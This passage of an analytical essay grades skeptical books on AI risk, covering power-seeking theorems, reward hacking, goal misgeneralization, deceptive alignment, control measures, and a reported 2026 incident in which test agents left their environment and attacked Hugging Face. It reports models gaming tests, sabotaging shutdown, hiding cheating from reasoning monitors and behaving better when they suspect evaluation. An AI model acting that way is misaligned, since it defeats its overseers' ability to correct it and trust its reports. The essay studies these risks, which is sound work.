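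Turner's group also proved a more general version of the switch example, which Thorstad (2026) explains with a small virtual world in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent can shut down, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right that allows slightly more ways of moving around. If any set of rewards for these places is shuffled among them in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favor the right-hand room over the left as the reverse, and the same is true of either room over shutting down. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them. They also conjectured, without proof, that the agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

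The switch example assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, always picks the one with the highest score, and can reliably bring it about. It also assumes that nothing in the way the agent was made biases it toward A. (The scores don't have to be independent. Ties aside, the answer is still 3/4 as long as every way of assigning a given set of scores to the four outcomes is equally likely.) Whoever set up the example also chose to count being switched off as one outcome and staying on as three.

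Thorstad shows how much depends on that last decision by replacing the off switch with a door to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 97 states and the outside world still has three, the same arithmetic gives a 97 percent chance that the agent's favorite is in Dreamland. By this reasoning, engineers could solve the shutdown problem by telling their machines about Dreamland. That seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. If so, counting outcomes is a poor guide to what agents want, and the original 3/4 is in doubt as well.

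A defender could answer that B, C and D differ in the outside world, where most goals worth giving a machine have to be achieved. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on some knowledge of the machine's goals, and the calculation was supposed to work without any.

### Goals that come from training

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what would follow if an AI's goals were random. Gallow considers it a fair objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any other particular thing, but sets the objection aside.

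Little follows from assuming that an agent's desires are random. In a one-off choice between two actions with different consequences, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow does find three biases, toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward actions that offer more choices later, as in the switch example. But Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. A new and disruptive agent might even leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author go further on one point, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

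Gallow and Thorstad both object that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars but doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. So even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents would pursue it. Those that did might also stop well short of taking over, just as most people try to earn money but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. The argument for catastrophe requires that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

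Thorstad also argues that shuffled goals reveal little about any particular agent, because an agent acts on the goals it has. The shuffled versions matter only if slightly different training could easily have produced them, and the theorem provides no evidence that it could.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, including gambles between outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position expands the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

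But in most real choices, an agent gains some possibilities and loses others. With four outcomes again, an agent could have one of two kinds of power. A veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which gives three outcomes a score of 1 and the fourth a score of 0, expects a score of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. A fussy agent, which gives one outcome a 1 and the rest 0, expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. So nobody can say which kind of power an agent will seek without knowing more about its goals.

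Tarsney thinks the thesis is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty. Almost any agent would find that tempting, unless it expected to do very well anyway or stood to lose a great deal by trying. In a crowded world where no agent can hope for that much power and seeking it is dangerous, the thesis may predict fairly little.

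These papers show that nobody can prove from mathematics alone that a trained system will resist being switched off. Defenders of the risk argument don't need such a proof, because they can point to the goals that companies actually train for. An agent assigned to run a supply chain for a year can't do so while it is off, however unusual its goal would be in a random draw. If it accepts shutdown anyway, it will be because it has other values that matter more, which is the same sort of reason that Thorstad doesn't rob banks. Whether training reliably provides those values is a separate question.

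### A taste for domination

Few of the skeptical books seem to present this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor state it clearly in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, saying that a paperclip maximizer would seek power and resources because these would help it make paper clips. Bender and Hanna name the paperclip maximizer in the same sentence as the Terminator, but the Terminator's mission is to kill people, while the paperclip maximizer kills them because they are in the way. Landgrebe and Smith attack an earlier step, and Thorstad cites their book as a challenge to the premise that anyone could build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity.

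Pinker thinks that people who worry about machines wanting power are projecting their own evolved taste for dominance onto machines. He is addressing a different argument from instrumental convergence.

That answer doesn't rebut the argument, because Omohundro and Bostrom don't assume that a machine would enjoy being in charge. The machine that calculates π would take power only as a way to produce more digits, and it would give that power up if doing so produced them faster.

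Pinker's example of the obliging shmoo has the same problem. A shmoo that wants only for people to eat it still has a reason to avoid dying of disease first. If it wants to feed as many people as possible, it also has a reason to acquire more land, cooking equipment and shmoos. It has these reasons even if it has no alpha-male desire to dominate.

Pinker could repair the argument by pointing out that power would be useful to nearly everyone, yet people without a desire to dominate rarely try to rule the world. This is a good point, and close to Thorstad's about the bank. But people hold back partly because they care about other things and partly because they expect to fail. A machine would care about other things only if its training made it do so, and it would have less reason to expect failure as it became more capable.

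### Where human power comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor give the strongest reply in any of the skeptical books. They answer the common argument by analogy that people have power over chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would have power over people.

*AI Snake Oil* answers that human power comes mainly from technology, not brains, in passages from chapter 5 that appear in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, a favorable review in Understanding AI. Prehistoric people had much the same brains as people today but were "only slightly more capable at shaping the environment than animals were". People today are more powerful because they have more tools and knowledge. AI adds to these, so it makes people more powerful too. "We are the 'superintelligent' beings" that everyone is afraid of, the book says. It argues that there is no reason to expect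 AI acting alone, or in defiance of its creators, to be more capable than people who have AI to help them.

The reviewer also argues that intelligence gave people power mainly by letting them form large societies, in which some could specialize in mining or metalworking and, later, in building aircraft carriers. On this view, a genius or a machine without a society would have little power. Even if some AI systems went rogue, people would probably have other AI systems to defend them.

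The history supports part of this conclusion. Intelligence alone can't explain the enormous growth in human power, since brains stayed much the same while it happened. But comparing people with similar brains can't show what a difference in intelligence would do. Chimpanzees have had just as long to invent metalworking and haven't, so intelligence seems to be necessary for building up technology, even if it also takes thousands of years and many people. A machine that could do science, run many copies of itself and coordinate them might not need to be a lone genius. It would still need mines, factories and laboratories, which people control.

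### Blocking the step from capability to power

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, turns this view of history into a plan for keeping control. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment and distinguish it from capability, or what a system can do. They then describe the feared disaster as a chain:

rising capability → rising power → loss of human control

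Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, unlike skeptics who expect progress to stall, but they deny that more capable systems must gain more power. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence have given up on keeping capable AI from gaining power and hope instead that alignment will make even an all-powerful system behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make sure that no AI system becomes that powerful.

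They propose methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Under the security principle of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what it needs for its job. An AI that schedules deliveries can't empty the company's bank account if it has no access to it. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, as they do in stock markets. Designers can make actions reversible, auditors can inspect systems before and during use, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones. In September 2025, the two authors wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

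This is a good reply to instrumental convergence because it doesn't depend on the machine's goals. A system may have every reason to seek power and still be blocked from gaining it. The reply also fits Tarsney's analysis, since such barriers keep the machine in the kind of world where near-absolute power is out of reach and trying to seize it is risky.

### Handing over the keys

An AI would not have to seize power if people gave it power themselves. A company might, for example, give an AI its bank password to save time.

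Narayanan and Kapoor see this danger. They call letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation", and they admit that requiring human approval for every action tends to fail, because either the human starts approving actions without reviewing them or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They expect the risks to act as a check, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and they want regulation to strengthen that check. They give the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and prospered, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind.

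The check works well for cars because crashes are public and everyone knows whose car it was. It worked badly in the essay's example of social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms, the harms were hard to trace to any one product, and regulators were slow to act. The owners of an AI manager that performed well for years would feel even less pressure to keep its remaining safeguards, since each good year would make them look like a waste of money. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, though armed forces may have the strongest motive to let machines make fast decisions without human approval.

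The other difficulty is that people with AI are at least as capable as AI alone only if the AI is actually helping them, and it may not keep doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a human with a computer can hardly do better than follow the computer's advice. They think few real-world tasks are like this. But in any that are, the human adds almost nothing, so it matters a great deal whether the computer can be trusted.

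The same problem affects AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Suppose each of three monitors misses a certain kind of sabotage 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only once in a thousand attempts, but if they share a blind spot from having the same developer and training, all three could miss it once in ten. The plan to supervise capable systems with simpler ones partly addresses this, since a simpler system may be easier to check and less able to conspire, but it would still have to be capable enough to understand what it was watching.

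### The persuasion prediction

Many safeguards rely on a person who can refuse, so it matters how easily an AI could persuade that person. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting events such as elections, because they think trained humans are already close to the limit of what is possible in both. They add that the control problem becomes much easier if the worry about superhuman persuasion is unfounded.

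*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since tested AI against very persuasive people. In the first experiment, British participants discussed a political issue by text with either an AI system or a human. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the issues and received cash bonuses for success. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. After 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the AI still won by 4.1 points.

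The AI systems won largely by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, the AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters.

In a later experiment, an AI competed with canvassers from a fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a real £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on what people gave from a new bonus.

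The donation results don't refute the prediction, because it is about people acting against their own interests, and giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly qualifies. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection more than a year before the results were published, in an essay that discusses an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate voluntarily, so such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous. Hackenburg and colleagues also call the £1 donation low-stakes.

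The results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed gives computers a decisive advantage in chess but is irrelevant in most areas, and they chose persuasion as an area where humans are near the limit of possible performance. In written conversation, the world's best debaters were not near that limit, and speed was a large part of the reason. Debaters might have matched the AI if they could paste in its replies, but then the AI would have been doing the persuading.

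A machine trying to get a password could persuade an engineer that handing it over was in the engineer's interest, so it might not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and that people mostly could not tell when their partner was making false claims.

This evidence doesn't show that an AI could talk anyone into anything. When the researchers contacted participants in the political experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas an engineer who guards a password can follow a rule against giving it to anyone.

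### Grades on power-seeking

The grades cover both parts of the argument, that a machine would have reason to seek power and that it could succeed. A grade of "None" means that the author's main case rests on other arguments, so it should not count as a zero.

| Book | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | 2 (provisional) | They argue that a rogue AI could not outdo people who have AI. Their essay would earn a 3, because it also addresses deceptive systems and the temptation to hand over control. |
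| Pinker, *Enlightenment Now* | 1 | He answers a machine that loves power, while the thesis is about one that finds power useful. |
| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | 1 (provisional) | They mention the paperclip maximizer in the same breath as the Terminator. |
| Becker, *More Everything Forever* | None | His reported objections concern self-reflection and the pace of progress. |
| Doctorow, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | None | He denies that more chips and data could produce a superintelligence. |
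| Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | None | He disputes that true AI is inevitable. |
| Landgrebe and Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* | None | They argue that a machine able to take power is impossible to build. |

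## Misalignment from training: whether developers get the goals they intend

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI systems from gaining power, whatever goals those systems have. The barriers they propose matter more because developers can't directly give a large language model the goals they want. Developers choose the examples it learns from and the behavior they reward, and they find out afterward what kind of system they have made. The claim of misalignment from training is that this process can produce a model that behaves well but has the wrong goals.

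### How reward shapes a model

A large language model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces from a given input. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the model passages from a huge collection of human writing. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including mathematical proofs and phishing emails.

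Next, developers usually train the model on sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as they would like. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader can be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgments, or a program that checks whether a piece of code runs. In its simplest form, the update to the weights is

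change in weights ∝ (score − average score) × (direction that makes this attempt more likely)

so attempts that score above average become more likely and the others become less likely.

The formula includes the score and the attempt, but not the motive. Suppose one version of a model tells a user the truth because it cares about the user, and another because truthful answers tend to score well. If they write the same words, they get the same score. Reward selects behavior directly, and goals only through the behavior they produce during training.

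In the podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (Borel and Rothschild, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who used to work on forecasting at OpenAI, calls a modern AI system "code that nobody wrote". He says training begins with a random tangle of circuitry and ends with one that is very good at scoring highly, and the developers don't know how it does so.

Graders also make mistakes, and training can reinforce behavior that exploits them. Suppose a coding model can solve a problem honestly, which passes the automatic tests 60 percent of the time, or write code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers, which passes 90 percent of the time. A reviewer spots the trick with probability *c* and gives it a zero. The trick's average score is then 0.9 × (1 − *c*), compared with 0.6 for honest work, so the trick scores higher if the reviewer catches it less than a third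 of the time. Training with a better reviewer might teach the model to work honestly, or to use a trick that this reviewer misses.

### The boat, the coin and the speed camera

Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which a player gets by hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race, which anyone watching could quickly see was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this case in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming or reward hacking, and it is what MIRI means by a failure of outer alignment.

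An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was at the far right end of every training level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped skillfully, but it often went straight past the coin to the end of the level.

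Nobody had rewarded the agent for reaching the end, but in training "get the coin" and "go to the end" had always led to the same moves, so the reward did not distinguish between them. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. Developers can fix a coincidence like this once they notice it, but the coincidences in a language model's training are harder to list. Answers that help the user often also please the grader and look thorough, and a model could have learned to aim for any of the three.

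A more capable system could behave well *because* it is in training or being tested, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The system must have goals that differ from the intended ones, be able to tell when developers are watching, and expect them to retrain it if they see what it would otherwise do. It would be like a driver who slows down for speed cameras. The cameras don't measure the car's speed between them, and adding more visible cameras helps only on the stretches they cover.

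### Which machine the books attack

In Pinker's examples from *Enlightenment Now*, the flooded town and the compulsory dopamine drip, people choose a bad target and the machine pursues it literally, as in the boat example. Pinker replies that no engineer would be so foolish and no intelligent machine so obtuse. Neither reply answers the CoinRun case, in which the researchers chose a sensible reward and the agent was good at the game. The second reply also would not apply to a system that understood what its developers wanted but did not share their goals.

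Some respected writers still use the older picture. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier compares today's models to a genie, King Midas, the golem of Prague and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He argues that the models do what people ask, but in ways that people neither expect nor want. That describes the boat well, but it leaves out the possibility that a system has picked up an aim that nobody asked for, even in a badly worded request.

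Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted the most on this subject. In 2023 Narayanan told Semafor that the case for urgent action on existential risk was a "tower of fallacies", one of which was that AI would "go rogue" and have its own agency. *AI Snake Oil*, published a year later, makes more specific objections. The economist Jason Furman, who admires the chapter, describes two of them in a reader's review. One is that a paperclip maximizer could not exist without humanlike understanding, and the other is that work on alignment is premature because nobody knows what the future technology will be. Furman's review is the only source here for the first objection, which resembles Pinker's. For the second, Understanding AI quotes the book, which calls present alignment research on a hypothetical superintelligence "inherently limited".

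The 2025 essay adds most of the two authors' material on training: the argument that bad systems fail early, the discussion of deception, and the boat example. Paul Ohm, reviewing the book and the later essays together for the law journal Jotwell, found that the book presents its main arguments against catastrophe in "inchoate form" and that the later essays develop them. Ohm was referring to the arguments about slow adoption and premature safety laws, but the same is true of those about misalignment.

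Even the essay starts from the older picture. It calls a system misaligned when it works as designed or commanded but the design or command failed to capture what people intended, because specifying an objective completely and correctly is hard. CoinRun fits that definition poorly, since the researchers specified the objective correctly. The essay then introduces deceptive alignment as a more sophisticated version of the worry and concedes that leading models have already shown some deception.

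A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, quotes Bender and Hanna's summary of the doom scenario, in which machines become "sentient" enough to have preferences very different from humanity's. The summary doesn't explain where those preferences would come from, so a reader can't judge whether training is likely to produce them.

### Whether a bad machine would fail early

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known reply is that a robot that stole paper clips would be taken out of use. Their 2025 essay calls this kind of early exposure a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology. A bank, for example, does not let software make lending decisions before trying it on less important tasks.

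This is a strong reply to the boat example, because the failure was easy to see and did little harm. It is a weaker reply to the coin example. Trials expose a wrong goal only if they include a situation where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different actions, and small jobs differ from large ones in some of the ways that matter most. An AI that has handled a petty-cash account honestly for a year has never had the chance to move a billion dollars, and a trial that gave it that chance would no longer be low-stakes.

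This reply is not enough on its own against deceptive alignment, as the paper acknowledges, because a deceptive system would pass any trial it recognized as a trial. The paper therefore adds a second reply, calling deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Safety evaluations of powerful models already look for deception, and AI can help detect it as well as practice it. Defenders can also examine the inside of the system, which they can't do with a dishonest employee. If they still miss something, there are other safeguards meant to keep the system from doing damage.

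These advantages are real, but the value of seeing inside a model depends on whether people can interpret what they find, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Kokotajlo guessed in 2024 that the science of doing this, called interpretability, would need perhaps ten more years at its pace at the time. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." Likewise, calling something an engineering problem identifies the kind of work it needs but doesn't settle whether that work will be done in time.

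### The July 2026 incident

If the early-failure reply is right, misbehavior should appear while the stakes are low, and developers should notice and fix it. This prediction was tested in July 2026.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models instead broke out of the test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, took part in an outside investigation. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

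Schneier writes that the agents thought they could read the answers there and so avoid solving the puzzles. But METR (2026), whose investigators accepted no payment from OpenAI, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. In both accounts they were attending to the grade, which is what training rewards, rather than misunderstanding an instruction as a literal-minded genie would. We can't tell from the incident whether they had learned to care about grades as such or only that such methods work.

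Parts of the story support Narayanan and Kapoor, because an accident with a normal technology might unfold and be investigated in much the same way. The agents failed during an evaluation, before anyone had trusted them with something like a power grid. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, and the immediate damage was limited. OpenAI then disclosed what had happened and gave the investigators more than a thousand complete transcripts.

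But the low-stakes test harmed a company that had not agreed to take part, so its stakes were higher than the testers thought. The early-failure reply also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and the developers were not the first to notice this one. Booth notes that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Anthropic disclosed breakouts too, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff at both companies initially did not notice.

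Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the newspaper that the companies were moving too fast to do things well. She attributes the problem more to the institutions than to the machines, as Narayanan and Kapoor would too. But their reply assumes that organizations normally extend trust carefully, which the companies Toner describes are not doing.

The essay also predicts that agents trained to maximize a single objective over a long period will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended situations. The July agents were effective, though they may not have been trained this way. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to cheat so often on METR's tests that METR could not confidently measure its abilities. This cheating was a plain failure in low-stakes use, and people caught it.

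### "Models Don't Go Rogue"

Bender and Hanna responded in their newsletter with *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, written with Decca Muldowney in September 2026. They recommend Eryk Salvaggio's article "Models Don't Go Rogue", which they describe in one line as dispelling the idea that OpenAI had models that "escaped containment".

Other experts share the complaint if it is about the word "rogue". Newport, a computer scientist who doubts the alarming reading, collected several sensational headlines, including one from the Associated Press that mentioned James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*. Scientific American objects that "rogue" suggests a machine that rebelled or became malicious, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who denies that the agent ran amok. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos explains that models pursue an assigned goal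 by any available means unless their developers explicitly trained them not to.

Cappos's explanation involves no rebellion and is very nearly the same as the risk argument's. The claim about training requires only that training leave a gap between what the machine pursues and what its makers wanted, not that the machine turn against them. A test agent that breaks into another company's network has such a gap, and the reply that "it was only optimizing its score" describes the mechanism the argument proposes.

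The complaint is harder to defend if it means that the agents never left their test environment, because OpenAI itself announced that they had.

### Misbehavior that testers don't see

The incident was loud. A test of the second reply, that deception is a manageable engineering problem, needs evidence about quieter misbehavior.

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to spot bad intentions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks while a second model read its reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. When the researchers reduced the model's reward for flagged reasoning and trained it hard enough, it learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning but still cheated at a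 substantial rate.

The coding example above shows why, because the penalty lowered the reward only for shortcuts that appeared in the reasoning. A dashboard that counted only those shortcuts would have shown a great improvement. A model can shift to shortcuts it doesn't mention without any scheming, since the update makes unpunished attempts more likely. Carlsmith had much the same worry about penalties for lying.

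However, Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor would see this as ordinary engineering, in which everyone learns a rule from a fault. The rule protects the reasoning as a source of evidence, but it doesn't tell developers how to stop the shortcuts.

A second difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This result doesn't show that models wonder whether they are being tested when nobody asks, let alone that they behave differently because of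 it.

Suspicion still makes good results less informative. Imagine a system that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and otherwise misbehaves one time in 20. If it suspects a fraction *s* of its tests, the probability that *n* tests expose it is

1 − (1 − (1 − *s*) × 0.05)ⁿ

With *s* at 50 percent, 100 tests expose it 92 percent of the time. With *s* at 95 percent, they expose it only 22 percent of the time, and testers would need about 1,000 tests to reach 92 percent again. A skeptic can fairly answer that companies can run 1,000 tests. The calculation also assumes that the unsuspected tests resemble the situations that matter, an assumption that is the weak point of the early-failure reply too.

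A system that always suspected it was being tested, even in real use, would have to behave well all the time. The dangerous system is one that can tell tests from real use, and a real chance to do something drastic and irreversible may be easier to recognize as real than an ordinary task.

### Evidence that training can work

Other results are more encouraging. In *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic reported that its two new models were 65 percent less likely than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that especially invite them. Part of that drop could come from the new models recognizing tests more often and behaving well during them, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

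In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported tests in which models worked through math problems after Palisade warned them that their computer would shut down and told them to allow it. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs and its codex-mini did so in 12, while the models that Palisade tested from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time. Palisade suspected that OpenAI's training had rewarded models more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions.

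Some companies' models did not show such behavior, so training by reward doesn't always produce it, and developers' choices evidently matter a great deal. That is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of an engineering problem. But low rates are less comforting at scale, since a company whose agents cheated on 1 percent of a million tasks would still have 10,000 cases of cheating.

Some researchers have become more hopeful about alignment. Transformer reported early in 2026 that David Dalrymple, who directs a program at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. One reason for the optimism is that pretraining on human writing now seems to give models an understanding of human values, so developers don't have to build it up by trial and error. In 2019 leading researchers still debated whether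 an AI could ever learn to understand those values.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier disputes their argument that AIs are "grown, not crafted" and will therefore have alien goals. Today's AIs are grown on human text, and Collier points out that when they misbehave, the motives are usually easy to understand. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps people using the product. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the hostile outbursts of "Sydney", Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, but such outbursts have become extremely rare because developers found ways to prevent them.

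Collier is persuasive on alienness, but the point may matter less than it seems, because a goal can be comprehensible and still be wrong. A flattering chatbot illustrates the coin problem, since pleasing the user sometimes differed from helping the user and the model had learned to please. A comprehensible wrong goal is easier to anticipate, though, and developers who anticipate it can change the training to separate it from the intended goal, as moving the coin does.

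### Alignment work on machines nobody has built

*AI Snake Oil* objects that nobody can do much now to align a superintelligence. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, the book argues that people can only speculate about which techniques would work, and that "we just can't know for sure" until somebody builds one.

Many alignment researchers would agree with most of this. Leike says the field is still working "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has faced it yet. As a partial way around this, researchers deliberately train small, flawed systems and test remedies on them. They call these systems model organisms, after the species biologists study in the lab, such as fruit flies. The results apply to later systems only to the extent that those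 systems resemble present ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares, as Collier reads them, think superintelligence will differ so much from current models that studying current models is useless. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known skeptics of AI risk, are therefore closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than to alignment researchers on the value of present alignment research. They disagree about what to do instead. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should protect specific targets, for example by regulating laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

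Those protections are worth having in either case, but the premise doesn't support the view that training will turn out well. If nobody can know in advance which methods will produce the intended goals, developers can't know that their current methods will. In the 2024 podcast, Narayanan told Borel and Rothschild that the outcome of AI that can do any economically valuable task is "less a matter of how the technology behaves" than of how people govern it. That is plausible for a technology that follows instructions, but it is disputed whether such AI will.

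### Whether alignment assumes that AI is inevitable

Bender and Hanna instead object that alignment contains "a premise with which we fundamentally disagree: that AI development is inevitable", in a passage that *"The AI Con" Con* reproduces. They give four reasons for rejecting it: what companies now develop as AI neither works for nor helps most people on Earth; nobody has a clear definition of AI; no solid evidence shows that research is on a path toward that undefined goal; and mass automation is not socially desirable. In a passage from page 138 that Bender and colleagues quote in their newsletter, Bender and Hanna attribute the belief in inevitability to both enthusiasts and doomers.

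They are right that companies like to present their plans as inevitable. But the reviewer rightly answers that people can prepare for bioweapons without thinking that anyone is bound to develop them. Yudkowsky and Soares are a clearer counterexample. They are about as pessimistic as anyone about alignment, but they want governments to prevent superintelligence, which they would hardly bother with if they thought it was inevitable. By Collier's account, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

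The objection also doesn't address the claim that if a company trains a capable system by rewarding its behavior, the system may end up with goals the company did not intend. That can be true even if the company was free not to train the system. The agent that ran past the coin is an example, since no one had to build it.

Whether AI is inevitable affects what people should do about the risk. If developers can't reliably get the goals they intend, and they can choose whether to build the machine, they have a good reason not to build it. Bender and Hanna could therefore have used misalignment to support their own conclusion. Only their claim about capability, that the technology doesn't work, would defeat the risk argument, because a sufficiently incapable machine is safe with any goal.

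### Grades on training

The grades apply to the books, so arguments that appear only in later essays don't raise them. "None" again means that an author's known objections are to other arguments.

| Book | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | 1 (provisional) | The known passages answer a machine without humanlike understanding and call alignment research premature. The 2025 essay would earn a 3, because it goes on to answer deceptive alignment. |
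| Pinker, *Enlightenment Now* | 1 | He answers a machine that takes a badly chosen order too literally. |
| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | 1 (provisional) | They reject alignment for assuming that AI is inevitable, which the claim about training does not assume. |
| Becker, *More Everything Forever* | None | His reported objections concern self-reflection and the pace of progress. |
| Doctorow, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | None | He denies that more chips and data could produce a superintelligence. |
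| Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | None | He disputes that true AI is inevitable. |
| Landgrebe and Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* | None | They argue that no training could produce such a machine. |

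## Takeoff: whether AI could improve itself quickly

Companies can learn from an AI's small failures only if they have time to act on what they learn. If a model that misbehaves in March has a far more capable successor by May, the lesson may come too late. The claim about takeoff is that AI could improve this quickly, mainly by taking over AI research.

### Good's argument

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably"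 be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

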